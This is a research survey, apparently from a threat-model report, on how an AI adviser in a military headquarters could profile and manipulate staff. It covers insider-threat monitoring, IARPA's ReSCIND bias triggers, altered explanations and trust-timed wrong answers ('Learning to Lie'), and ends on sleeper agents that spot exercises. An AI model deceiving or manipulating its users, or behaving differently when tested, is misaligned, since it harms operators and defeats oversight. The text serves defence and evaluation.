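A stated vulnerability is one that a message or file reports outright, such as a debt, an affair or a failed medical test. A language model can find it through reading comprehension alone, without a theory of personality. A model can also go through years of mail from everyone in a headquarters, which no intelligence service has enough readers to do. In the blackmail experiment described in a later section, the model learned of an affair by reading company e-mail.

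A writer may state a vulnerability outright, a reader may deduce it from stated facts, or a reader may only be able to estimate it. An officer who asks for a pay advance twice and sells his car hasn't mentioned a debt, but a reader might suspect one. Staab and colleagues' results give some indication of how accuracy changes along this range, because they graded each fact by how hard it was for a person to work out. On five of the eight attributes, GPT-4 was right about 85% of the time at the easiest level, where writers often gave the fact directly, and 69% at the hardest. They then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed places, ages, organisations and similar details. Accuracy fell to 44% at the easiest level, but only to 62% at the hardest. There were very few facts at the hardest level, so the 69% and 62% figures are rough. Still, removing explicit details protects people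 mainly against readers who rely on those details.

Stated vulnerabilities can also be wrong, because people joke about being broke, exaggerate to get sympathy and pay off debts without announcing it. But an attacker can check a stated debt against other records, and can mention it to the officer with some confidence that it will frighten him. An attacker can't blackmail an officer with a neuroticism score, but might use it to choose the tone or timing of a message. The experiments on personalised persuasion address whether this makes a message more persuasive.

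### What a military network holds about its staff

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, describes SureView, a commercial monitoring tool used in the ADAMS tests. The tool runs on each workstation and captures log-ins, opened files, e-mails, instant messages, print jobs, web addresses and running programs. It collected about 1,000 actions per person per day. A military headquarters can keep the same kinds of record, along with operational chat and watch logs. Personnel and security-clearance files contain less text but state more vulnerabilities directly, since they may list debts, disciplinary cases, family circumstances and foreign contacts.

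A targeting tool normally has no reason to see mail, monitoring logs or personnel files. These usually sit in separate systems, and permissions determine which accounts can open them. The ADAMS researchers worked under tighter limits, using the data in a closed facility with codes in place of user names. Subrahmanian (2015) writes in *Final Report for the DARPA ADAMS Project* that his team could work on the SureView data only at a defence contractor's site and only with US personnel, which limited the team's results.

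Organisations face steady pressure to connect these systems, often for good reasons. Senator and colleagues point out that telling misconduct from ordinary work often requires personnel records, organisation charts and working hours as well as computer logs. An assistant that searches an officer's mailbox to answer questions needs permission to read it. If the same assistant also helps rank targets, its access to the officer's private troubles depends on how an administrator has configured it.

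### ADAMS and the search for insider threats

Armed forces already search their staff's communications for signs of trouble as part of insider-threat monitoring. DARPA's *Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) Industry Day* (2010) illustrated the programme's purpose with the example of "a soldier in good mental health becoming homicidal or suicidal". Investigators often find warning signs after such a change, and DARPA wanted software that would find them in time to intervene. The programme focused on people who had started out as "good guys", and its intended users were counter-intelligence staff. The $35 million programme ran from 2011 to 2014.

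The main published tests did not involve soldiers. Senator and colleagues had two months of SureView records from about 5,500 people at an undisclosed company. An independent team added invented misconduct to the records of a few real employees, such as three colleagues stealing files to start a rival firm. The software scored how unusual each person's activity was each day. It used more than 100 measures, mostly counts, such as attachments sent or files copied to a removable drive, and made little use of what people wrote.

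On the October data, the best-scoring method for user-days had a 97.9% chance of ranking a random planted day above a random ordinary one. But only 44 of roughly 150,000 user-days contained planted activity, so, as with the overload detector described earlier, even a high-scoring method ranked many ordinary days near the top. An analyst who read the 1,000 highest-ranked days would have found 11 of the 44, along with 989 days on which nothing was known to have happened. Finding 37 of the 44 would have meant reading 5,000 days. A random sample of 1,000 days would probably have included none of the 44, so the method was still far better than chance.

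However, an analyst may need only a single day's activity to expose a whole group. Young and colleagues report that October's two groups of thieves first appeared at ranks 17 and 13, mainly because of a surge in file activity. Those ranks come from the best detector, which the researchers could identify only after they had the answers. A method that combined detectors without using the answers scored between 0.72 and 0.90 over eight months, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

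Other teams also reported success on invented cases. Subrahmanian's team found 32 of 37 incidents planted in a synthetic dataset, but he calls the absence of real malicious users a major flaw in the programme's data. To get closer to real behaviour, his team had 795 online workers play a game in which a few tried to steal information. The thieves sent data out of the organisation 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.7 for the others. Contrary to earlier findings, they did not copy significantly more to USB drives.

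*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the system Senator's team had built was being handed over to operational users. Its developers had by then tested it on 16 months of data, still with planted misconduct. A thief has to copy files, which leaves a trace in the logs, but a soldier in despair may do nothing unusual on a computer. Success at finding thieves is therefore weak evidence that the software could have found the soldier in DARPA's example.

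More recent benchmarks use language models but make the search easier. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), about 105 of the 2,904 synthetic records (3.6%) are relevant, and the rest are noise. In the October ADAMS data, each group of thieves accounted for about 0.0003% of the recorded actions. A model could do well on the benchmark and still overwhelm a counter-intelligence office with false alarms.

An AI system trying to influence a headquarters would have an easier search than counter-intelligence staff, who have to find one dangerous person among thousands. The system can already identify who is on watch and needs only something useful about that person, such as an ordinary worry, which is far more common than treason.

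### From benchmark to barracks

Military messages are short. Staab and colleagues worked with about eleven comments per person, many from forums that invite people to talk about themselves. A watch log, by contrast, consists of times, grid references and acknowledgements, and a hundred acknowledgements may reveal less about an officer than one complaint about her commute. The timing of her acknowledgements is evidence more of her workload or fatigue than of her character.

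Jargon is another problem. Brdiczka and colleagues counted positive and negative words. With a civilian word list, that method would rate much of a targeting cell's chat as hostile, because "kill" and "destroy" are routine there. A modern language model would handle the context better, though its training data may include little of a particular unit's slang. Comparing people with their own past partly avoids the problem. Senator and colleagues got their best results by ranking each day against the same user's other days, and the workload detectors likewise did better on people they had already measured.

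Military staff also usually know that their employer monitors the network. A sensible officer will discuss a debt or an affair on a private phone, so the system will miss most vulnerabilities that people state outright and have to rely on writing style, which is a weaker source. People with something to hide may go further, and Young and colleagues warn that an insider who changes gradually can make misconduct look like part of a normal baseline. The search for this topic found no public test of inferring personality or distress from military chat, and *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a shortage of real-world datasets even for civilian attribute inference.

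People may write less cautiously when the reader is a helpful machine. *Beyond PII* cites research suggesting that people disclose more than they intend to chatbots that seem human. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. The users were also programs, instructed not to reveal these facts, but the chatbot's first guesses were right 59% of the time. A decision-support system with a chat window might not need such tactics, because an officer might paste in a letter to his bank and ask for help with the wording.

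## The US programme that uses hackers' biases to slow them down

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began the ReSCIND research programme in late 2023 to build software that estimates hackers' psychological weaknesses from computer logs and uses them to waste the hackers' time. The targets are people who have broken into a network, not friendly operators. The monitoring programmes described so far mostly just estimated a person's state or used the estimate to help that person. ReSCIND was meant to build all four steps of the manipulation threat, including choosing what to show the target.

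In IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* (2023), the programme manager, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, predicts that "wasted time and effort" will delay attacks and expose attackers sooner. She based her confidence on earlier experiments with decoys, which are fake machines that defenders place on a network. These decoys were not tailored to hackers' psychology. One of the experiments, the Tularosa study, gave about 130 professional red-teamers (hackers whom organisations hire to test their defences) two days to attack a simulated network. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that deception hindered their progress towards real targets, and that those who believed they were being deceived were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) adds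 that participants who knew about the deception took much longer before acting.

### Sensors and triggers

In ReSCIND, a "cognitive vulnerability" is any bias, mental limit, emotional state or physical weakness that can make a hacker less effective. Bias sensors estimate these vulnerabilities from data that a network's defenders normally have, such as traffic records and security alerts. Bias triggers provoke or intensify them by changing something on the network. For example, if a sensor indicated that an intruder hates to abandon work, a trigger could present a locked file that never opens.

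The call for proposals, IARPA's *Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses (ReSCIND) Program* (2023), set out three phases over 45 months. Contractors would spend 18 months finding relevant biases and testing sensors and triggers. They would then have 15 months to combine the sensors and triggers into defences that select a trigger based on a sensor's reading. In the final 12 months they would build models that predict how hackers react and an automated system that chooses among the defences as an attack unfolds.

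IARPA also set numerical targets, using a measure called Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individuals vary. Triggers had to reach a d of 0.3 in the first phase, meaning the average person exposed to a trigger would score higher on the bias than about 62% of people who weren't. The target rose to 0.5 for the second phase and 0.7 for the third. The second phase also required large practical effects. For example, if hackers stole ten files from a network with ordinary defences, they should steal no more than five from one with the new defences.

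Five organisations lead the research teams: Charles River Analytics, GrammaTech, Peraton Labs, Raytheon's research centre and SRI International. IARPA's web page for the programme, *ReSCIND*, reports more than 20 studies with human subjects. The last phase was originally scheduled to end in about August 2027, but the page does not confirm that the later phases have taken place. The ReSCIND experiments described below date from the first phase.

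### The GAMBiT experiments

The most detailed results come from GAMBiT, the Raytheon team's project. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 61 people who had passed a test of hacking skill. Each spent two eight-hour days trying to break into a simulated small company and steal valuable data. The network had 38 virtual machines, and the only workable route to the best-protected data ran through 13 of them.

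The experiment had three rounds between July 2024 and March 2025. Nineteen people attacked a network with triggers, then 20 attacked one without them, and finally 22 attacked one with improved triggers in more prominent places. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the data, lists 20 people in the last round.

The table lists the five triggers that participants met most often. The counts are out of 19 participants, judging by the percentages published with them.

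| Bias | Meaning | What the hacker found | Met it | Acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Caring more about avoiding a loss than making an equal gain | A note offering a quick but risky shortcut | 17 | 12 |
| Base-rate neglect | Trusting a telling detail over how common something is | Accounts that looked powerful but were not | 13 | 9 |
| Sunk cost | Continuing because of effort already spent | A decoy file with a password | 18 | 10 |
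| Confirmation bias, with sunk cost | Favouring evidence for an existing belief | A command that no longer worked as expected | 14 | 8 |
| Availability | Favouring what is familiar or easy to recall | Files with eye-catching names | 10 | 6 |

Acting on a trigger is weak evidence of a bias. Even an unbiased intruder might open a file with a promising name, because such files are often valuable.

The triggers most clearly affected where the hackers directed their effort. Participants aimed an average of 68% of their commands at the 13 machines on the route in the round without triggers, and 50% in the last round, which had triggers. If the triggers had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003). The effect size (d) was roughly 0.95, far above IARPA's first target, although that target concerned the bias itself rather than the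 hacker's success. Individual results varied about twice as widely with triggers, and the effect differed between more and less skilled participants, so some people were apparently much easier to divert than others.

The effect on progress was less certain. On a scale from 1 (the entry point) to 12 (the deepest targets), most participants never got past 2. Those who faced no triggers typically got further, but the difference only just met the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.0495).

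Beltz and colleagues measured detectability by counting alerts from Suricata, a program that flags suspicious network traffic, on one machine near the start of the route. The group with triggers set off more alerts (p = 0.038). However, the companion paper lists an expanded set of Suricata rules among the upgrades for the last round, and more rules could produce more alerts even if the hackers behaved the same way. The password-protected decoy was associated with fewer alerts, so a trigger that occupies a hacker may also make that hacker harder to detect.

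The evidence on delay is weaker still. Beltz and colleagues estimated how long participants spent on each trigger and found the longest times for the risky shortcut and the false administrator accounts. They acknowledge that they could not compare these times with the group that had no triggers. A hacker who spends an hour on a trigger might otherwise have spent it on a different dead end. Participants who met the false accounts, for example, took no more time or commands than the others to gain higher privileges on that machine. The altered command, which closed the hacker's session, produced no visible increase in attempts to log back in.

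The rounds also took place months apart. Beltz and colleagues recruited the last two groups together and used nearly identical procedures, but anything else that changed between November and March could have contributed to the differences.

### How software estimated a hacker's biases

In GAMBiT's sensors, a language model first converted security alerts into a timed list of attack techniques. A simulation program then compared the hacker's actions with those expected from five imaginary hackers, each with a different bias. As more actions arrived, the program updated the probability that the hacker had each bias.

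The rule for sunk cost shows how the program turned a psychological idea into arithmetic. It assumes that a hacker continues to attack a machine when:

expected reward ≥ −λ × effort already invested

Here λ (lambda) is the strength of the bias. Suppose a hacker has already put in ten points of effort, and the expected reward for continuing is −3. With λ at 0, the hacker stops, because −3 is less than 0. With λ at 0.5, the hacker continues, because −3 is greater than −5. When someone continues in such a case, the program raises its estimate of that person's sunk-cost bias.

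Some of the other rules are harder to defend. The score for base-rate neglect rises when a hacker repeats an action that has just worked or drops one that has just failed, though doing so is often sensible. The score for availability rises when a hacker goes after accounts with names like "admin", which Beltz and colleagues concede can be rational. The sensor for loss aversion treats caution as a sign of the bias, whereas the trigger counts a risky shortcut as the biased response. Both readings are possible, since a hacker may fear detection or fear losing time, but a defence that combined the sensor and the trigger might offer the shortcut to the hackers least likely to take it.

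The five probabilities always add up to 100%, so the output can rank a person's supposed biases but cannot indicate that the person has none. Beltz and colleagues checked the language model's labels for invented content, but they give no figures for how accurately the sensors identified people's biases.

Another ReSCIND study, *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025), applied a language model to the timestamped notes that professional hackers kept during a two-day exercise. These notes are closer to the messages discussed in the previous section. The paper presents the programme's premise, that a defence can detect and use attackers' emotions, only as a hypothesis.

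Questionnaires provided better evidence that individual differences matter. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from 33 GAMBiT participants, 17 from the round without triggers and 16 from the last round. Before the attack, everyone had completed four scales measuring reflective thinking, appetite for risk and resistance to being swayed by how a choice is worded. All four scales predicted which attack techniques people used. The triggers had no significant effect (p = 0.19).

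Both findings need qualification. The test of the triggers checked only whether they raised or lowered the overall number of techniques, so it could have missed a switch from one technique to another. In the questionnaire analysis, the counts varied about 3.6 times as much as expected under the statistical model. Kim and colleagues write that this makes their tests more conservative, but excess variation normally makes such tests too lenient. After a rough correction that divides each test result by 3.6, two of the four scales remain significant, reflective thinking and resistance to positive wording. A profile might therefore help to predict what a person will do, but these scores came from forms that the participants filled in willingly. An intruder would not fill in such a form, and a covert system in a command post could not ask operators to do so without attracting attention.

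### Representativeness and the capture-the-flag contests

SRI's team tested triggers in capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. According to *ASCEND*, SRI's web page for the project, 327 people from 59 countries took part online, at conferences and in a laboratory. Few were military staff, though two of the four participants in the laboratory exercise were US Navy cyber warfare technicians.

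Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, describe two challenges from conferences in Bangkok and Turin. The challenges targeted representativeness bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a pattern, and especially the tendency to read too much into a small sample. Players had to choose between two web pages, only one of which they could break into. The trigger for the bias was a log that mentioned the useless page more often than the vulnerable one. Each player was meant to face one challenge with the trigger and the other without it, which reduces the influence of differences between people.

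The trigger did not significantly change which page players tried first in either challenge at either conference. The researchers then compared how long visits lasted. In one challenge in Bangkok, visits to the useless page averaged 31 seconds among the seven players with the trigger and 9.5 seconds among the nine without it (p = 0.016). In the same challenge in Turin, where each version had 26 to 29 players, the trigger shortened visits to the vulnerable page from 17 to 6 seconds. The other challenge showed no comparable differences.

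Hitaj and colleagues measured each visit separately, although several visits could come from one player. If the statistical test treated visits as independent, it overstated the certainty of the result. Visit lengths also varied enormously, and in a further analysis they depended strongly on the conference and the challenge as well as the trigger. Hitaj and colleagues call the findings "slightly contradictory" and doubt that a short contest represents a long intrusion. They nevertheless describe an effective defence in their abstract, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

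### Individual fit, ordinary decoys and the size of the delay

None of these experiments tailored the triggers to the individual. GAMBiT placed the same triggers on every participant's network within a round, and SRI showed the same log to everyone in a given version. The sensors estimated biases, but those estimates did not determine what a hacker saw. IARPA planned to connect the two in the second and third phases. The published work includes attempts to observe hackers and estimate their biases, and separate evidence that changing the environment affects behaviour, but no demonstration of all these steps working together.

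It is also unknown whether using a psychological estimate makes a decoy more effective than an ordinary one. Most GAMBiT triggers were decoys, such as false accounts and tempting files, and the comparison group had no triggers. Any plausible trap could therefore have diverted the hackers, whatever bias it was meant to exploit. A test would need at least three groups: one facing ordinary decoys, one facing bias-based decoys assigned at random, and one facing bias-based decoys chosen from each person's profile. It would show that the profiles were useful only if the decoys diverted the third group more than the other two.

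An experiment outside ReSCIND, funded by the US Air Force's research office, gives some idea of what an ordinary decoy can do. Alasiri and Hasan, in *Studying Personality and Attacker Behavior in a Deceptive Multi-Stage Capture-the-Flag Environment*, asked 20 people, mostly beginners from graduate courses, to attack a simulated company for about two hours. Fourteen began with the decoy, an archive that looked valuable but that nobody could open in the time available, and spent a median of 42 minutes on it. Five of the 14 reached the next level, compared with four of the six who began with a real weakness.

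Everyone had the same archive, and personality did little to explain who chose it. The instructions presented it as the riskier option, yet the people who chose it scored slightly lower on risk-taking than those who did not. Alasiri and Hasan had no group without the archive, so the 42 minutes do not measure how long it delayed people. The six who began with the real weakness spent a median of 75 minutes on it.

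No figure from these experiments can serve as a general estimate of the delay. Only one direct comparison found that people spent longer on a false lead, by about 21 seconds per visit. GAMBiT found no significant delay when it compared how long participants took to gain higher privileges, and its estimates of time spent on triggers had no comparison group.

### From an intruder to a watch officer

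GAMBiT shows that ordinary-looking items on a computer can redirect skilled people without an adviser persuading them. The participants knew they were attacking a defended network and had good reason to expect tricks, yet those who faced triggers directed fewer of their commands where they would most help the attack. Skill and wariness would probably not protect a staff officer from this kind of manipulation either.

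Some parts of the manipulation would be easier against the watch officer than against an intruder. She trusts her decision-support system to help her and may not check what it shows, while an intruder has to wonder whether any file is a trap. The system also has months of records on her, whereas IARPA told its contractors to assume no prior knowledge of the attacker. The experiments on AI advisers in the next section more closely match the relationship between the officer and her system.

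But the officer can check what she sees in ways the hackers could not. ReSCIND's planned test network had no live users or administrators, and the call for proposals excluded attacks that depended on dealing with people. A watch officer can radio the unit, ask a colleague or wake the commander. In the Tularosa study, even suspicion slowed the attackers, which helped the defenders. An officer's suspicion could expose the manipulator, but it could also delay her decision. If she doubts her screen and spends her ten minutes verifying the report about the trucks, she may still miss the chance to halt the strike.

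Network defenders lose little when an intruder ignores a trap, so they can do without modelling the individual. A manipulator who risks discovery, as in the earlier false-alarm example, has more to gain from modelling the target. So although ReSCIND's published tests did not model individuals, that is not evidence that doing so would be useless against an officer.

The hackers had sixteen hours to explore and could recover from a wasted hour, whereas the watch officer has to make a single decision at the end of a long shift. GAMBiT provides only a hint about the effect of tiredness. One participant's encounters with triggers clustered on the second day. Beltz and colleagues suggest that fatigue, frustration and time pressure may have made that person more susceptible, but note that the participant may not have come across the triggers until then. Testing whether tiredness matters would require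 giving the same trigger to rested and tired people, which GAMBiT did not do.

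## AI advisers trained on a model of the person they advise

University and government researchers have connected the steps that ReSCIND's first phase left separate, but only on a small scale. In their experiments, one program learns to predict people's choices from records of earlier choices. A second program then searches for the rewards, explanations or answers that should produce a choice the researchers specify. The participants were students and paid online volunteers, and in the later experiments an AI advised them.

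### Three games against a learned model

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) developed a general version of this method and tested it on three simple games. They first trained a neural network to predict a player's next move, using records of people playing each game under ordinary conditions. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this artificial player, because training it on people would have taken far too many games. Finally, they tested the adversary on new human players. The *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists networks with only three to ten units for the human games, so predicting these choices did not require a network anywhere near the size of a modern language model.

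In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. Even so, when the researchers picked one square as the target, 157 new players chose it 70% of the time. The adversary tended to assign the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it, so players never saw most of them. Every face was accurate, like the information on the watch officer's screen.

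This game included all four steps of the manipulation threat. The software observed a player's choices, estimated what the player had learned, predicted the next choice and set the rewards accordingly. But the estimate covered only the player's history in the game, not stress, fatigue or personal problems. Dezfouli and colleagues also compared the 70% with an even split rather than with a group of people who received rewards at random.

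Simulations tested how much the adversary depended on having the right model. Against the artificial player trained on human data, the adversary built for that player achieved 76.4%. An adversary built for a standard learning formula, which keeps a running value for each option and updates it after every reward, achieved only 58.1% against the same player. Using the wrong model thus removed about 70% of the adversary's advantage over an even split. No people took part in this comparison, but it addresses a question that GAMBiT left open by showing that, in this game at least, a well-fitted model of the target made the adversary much more effective than a poorly fitted one.

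The second game tested attention. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and received no information about the person playing. The 139 people who played against it made an average of 11.7 errors, 23% more than the 9.5 made by people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, where earlier players had made more mistakes. It could increase errors using only a general pattern of declining attention, just as a fatigue estimate can come from a duty roster alone.

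In the third game, which involved trust, the human player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could give any part of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much to return. The researchers gave one version of the adversary the goal of earning as much as possible. It returned generous amounts early on, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a program that made random repayments. The researchers used the same method for another version but gave it the goal of equalising the two sides' earnings. The gap between its earnings and those of its 155 human players was smaller than the gap in either of the other conditions.

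### Explanations built to produce a decision

An AI adviser in a command post would be more likely to influence an officer through the reasons it displays than through small rewards. Li and Yin (2024) altered such reasons in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. With advice from an AI, their participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. Beside each recommendation, the screen showed how much each piece of information, such as a defendant's age or number of earlier crimes, counted for or against it.

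Li and Yin collected 15 decisions from each of 272 people. They trained a separate model for each task to predict a participant's answer from the case, the recommendation and the scores in the explanation. The models were right 65% to 79% of the time. The researchers then generated new scores by adjusting random numbers until the model predicted the decision they wanted. The new scores had to add up in favour of the AI's real recommendation, but otherwise did not reflect how the AI had reached it.

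In the hostile version, the altered scores were designed to make participants discriminate. For example, they pushed participants to judge men as high earners and women as low earners, and to expect black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. The recommendations stayed the same. Participants who saw altered scores made significantly more unfair decisions about income, reoffending and biased texts than those who saw genuine ones. The evidence for the same effect on decisions about toxic texts was weaker. Li and Yin measured unfairness as the gap between groups in wrong "yes" answers and the gap in wrong "no" answers, but they report each effect for only one of these measures.

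Participants rated the altered scores about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the genuine ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect the manipulation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that decisions changed, because the survey questions covered general impressions, not whether anything looked wrong. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with.

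It is also unclear how much the prediction model contributed, because Li and Yin did not compare their method with the simpler one of exaggerating the importance of a defendant's race by hand. They also did not model individuals. In the hostile version, everyone working on a given case received scores based on how people in general had responded.

The same models could also improve decisions. When Li and Yin used them to steer participants toward the answer most likely to be correct, accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, people shown genuine explanations were already more than 80% accurate. But the explanation scores chosen to help participants were no more truthful than those chosen to mislead them, and participants did not know that software had chosen the scores for their effect, so this was still manipulation, though for a good purpose. An armed force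 that used the technique to correct tired officers would teach them to rely on explanations that did not describe the system's reasoning.

### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Software can give a convincing explanation for wrong advice even if it has no model of its reader. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

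Participants said they relied mainly on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, wrong answers received an average rating of 4.53 and correct ones 4.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants relied on their own knowledge, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and correct ones 5.76.

The near tie in the first group exaggerates how thoroughly the explanations fooled people. Participants who spotted an error would often have credited their own knowledge, which would have moved that rating out of the group. Across all the ratings, correct answers scored roughly 0.37 points higher than incorrect ones, so people could tell the two apart to some extent, though not well. Fan and colleagues measured stated trust, and a person who rates an answer 4.5 out of 7 might still decline to act on it.

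On easy questions, people gave wrong answers an average trust rating of 3.69 and correct ones 4.98, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and business, but rated them about a point lower than correct ones in mathematics, history and law. The most trusted explanations generally resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and statistics or citations, while flattery and emotional appeals did worse. Military reports use a similar neutral style, so an officer cannot take that style as a sign of reliability.

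Some groups were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. People with a bachelor's or master's degree rated wrong answers nearly 0.6 points below correct ones, compared with 0.19 for those with less formal education. The gap was only 0.14 among people aged 18 to 24, who fill many junior posts in armed forces. But the study did not test professionals on material from their own jobs, and the benefit of relying on one's own knowledge suggests that specialist training could matter more than age.

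### A formula for trust

An adviser that is wrong too often loses its influence, so an attacker has to weigh the damage from each piece of bad advice against the trust it will cost. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple way to calculate that cost. Their purpose was to help robots recognise a loss of trust and repair it, and the US Army Research Laboratory partly funded the work. In their model, expected trust runs from 0 to 1:

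trust = α ÷ (α + β)

α rises by a fixed amount each time a person sees the machine succeed, and β rises by another fixed amount each time the person sees it fail. Both amounts and both starting values differ from person to person.

Guo and Yang tested the formula on 39 people who had handled four simulated drones while checking the drones' warnings about threats. Each person had rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, a failure affected trust more than a success did. Given ten ratings from a new person and then one more every ten trials, the formula had a typical error of 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale. It did not suit four people who reported almost no trust throughout, or others whose ratings swung widely.

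In the example below, both values start at 1, a correct answer adds 1 to α, and an error adds 3 to β. The weight of 3 is only an illustration.

| Stage | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After ten correct answers | 11 | 1 | 0.92 |
| After one error | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| After three more correct answers | 14 | 4 | 0.78 |

After this early error, it would take 33 correct answers to bring trust back to 0.92. A mistake after a long good record would lower trust much less. After 100 correct answers, trust would stand at 0.99, and the same error would lower it only to 0.96. Guo and Yang built this property into the formula because earlier research had found that trust stabilizes with experience. According to the formula, an adviser that has served a headquarters well for months could therefore give one piece of disastrous advice and lose hardly any trust. In practice,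 a fatal error would probably reduce trust more than a trivial one, but the formula treats every error alike.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated how an attacker might time the errors it causes. Simulated users stopped relying on an adviser that failed too often, so more frequent attacks did not always do more damage, and a few errors at moments of high reliance could do more. No people took part, so the result depends on the simulation's assumptions about trust. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes a possible attack that makes a tool less accurate without changing the performance information on its display. An operator who relied on that display would have no warning that the advice had become worse.

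### "Learning to Lie"

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested a trust-based attack with 75 university students in *Learning to Lie*, an experiment with funding from the US Army Research Office. The students formed 25 teams of three, and each team played 25 rounds of a trivia quiz with an AI assistant. In every round, the players chose a difficulty level, answered the question individually, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the options. Each player then divided a fixed number of points among the three players and the assistant. Only points given to a player or assistant with the correct answer counted towards the team's score. The players learned the correct answer before the next round.

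In the first ten rounds, the assistant made no attempt to mislead and was right 75% of the time. Trusting it was sensible because the questions were hard for people. A breakdown of 375 of the 625 rounds gives average accuracies of 63% on easy questions and 35% on hard ones, and the teams chose hard questions about half the time.

For the remaining 15 rounds, the assistant was adversarial, and the players did not know it. In each round, a program calculated whether a correct or an incorrect answer would harm the team more over the rounds it planned for. A wrong answer might lose the team points immediately, while a correct one could preserve the assistant's influence for later. When the assistant answered incorrectly, it gave the same wrong answer as a player with a good record, so its error did not stand out.

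Musaffar and colleagues built two versions of the attacker, which differed in how they predicted the players' trust.

- **Cognitive model (12 teams):** This version adapted Guo and Yang's formula. Both values started at 1, and the weights for successes and failures could differ between trust in the AI and trust in other players. The program estimated the weights from the first ten rounds.
- **Learned model (13 teams):** This version used a small neural network trained on data from earlier games. It predicted how players would divide their points from who had been right in the last five rounds and the current one.

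Teams facing the learned model scored significantly less per round than they had before the attack (p < 0.01). They also did worse than the teams facing the cognitive model (p < 0.05), whose own drop could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.12). Musaffar and colleagues chart the lost score but do not state the number of points, and the p-values do not indicate how large the loss was.

The cognitive model predicted how players would divide their points less accurately than the assumption that everyone would receive an equal share. The learned model was the most accurate of the three, although it used no theory of trust or information about personality. This suggests that an attacker would gain more from records of how people have responded to advice than from a psychological profile. But the two attackers also differed in how far ahead they planned and in how they calculated the harm to the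 team, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of better prediction.

The experiment also lacked two useful comparisons. No team completed the last 15 rounds with an assistant that stayed honest, so boredom or tiredness could have caused some of the decline. Harder questions are an unlikely cause, because the mix of difficulty levels hardly changed and accuracy on easy questions rose. More seriously, no team faced an assistant that gave the same number of wrong answers at random. A team that trusts its adviser will lose points if the adviser becomes less accurate for any reason. The experiment therefore shows that a hostile adviser can harm a team, but not how much of the harm came from predicting the players' trust.

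Under the learned model, the players became suspicious and gave steadily fewer points to the answers the assistant chose (p < 0.001). But they did not learn to trust their best player more. Musaffar and colleagues observe that the distrust came only after the team had suffered significant harm.

The researchers then gave records of the same games to four language models and asked them to divide the points. The instructions warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose, but all four models still scored significantly lower in the attack rounds. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams overall, and the other three did slightly worse. Newer models might do better, and an assistant that was merely less accurate would also have lowered these scores. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using a second AI to supervise the first, because a good record can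 mislead the second system too if it judges advice mainly by the adviser's record.

### A good record and a single decision

Defenders should not treat a good average record as evidence that advice is sound when it matters most. Suppose a decision-support system makes 500 recommendations in a month, and two of them concern whether to halt a strike. If it is wrong only about those two, its accuracy is 99.6%. A monthly report that gave only the average would make the system look excellent, and an officer who had worked with it all month would have good reason to trust it.

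Evaluators can avoid this by scoring advice on irreversible decisions separately from routine advice. This would be worthwhile even if nobody had tampered with the system, because software often does worse in rare situations that its training data barely covered. But a headquarters faces few irreversible decisions, so it would have to stage them in exercises, and it would need many of them. If a system gives sound advice in all 20 staged cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Sound advice in all of 60 cases would lower that limit to about 5%.

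These figures also apply to operations only if the system behaves the same way there as in exercises. A sleeper agent of the kind described earlier could pass every exercise. Reusing the same simulated message headings or call signs could make exercises easy for it to detect. Evaluators would do better to use realistic data and run some of the cases at night with tired staff.

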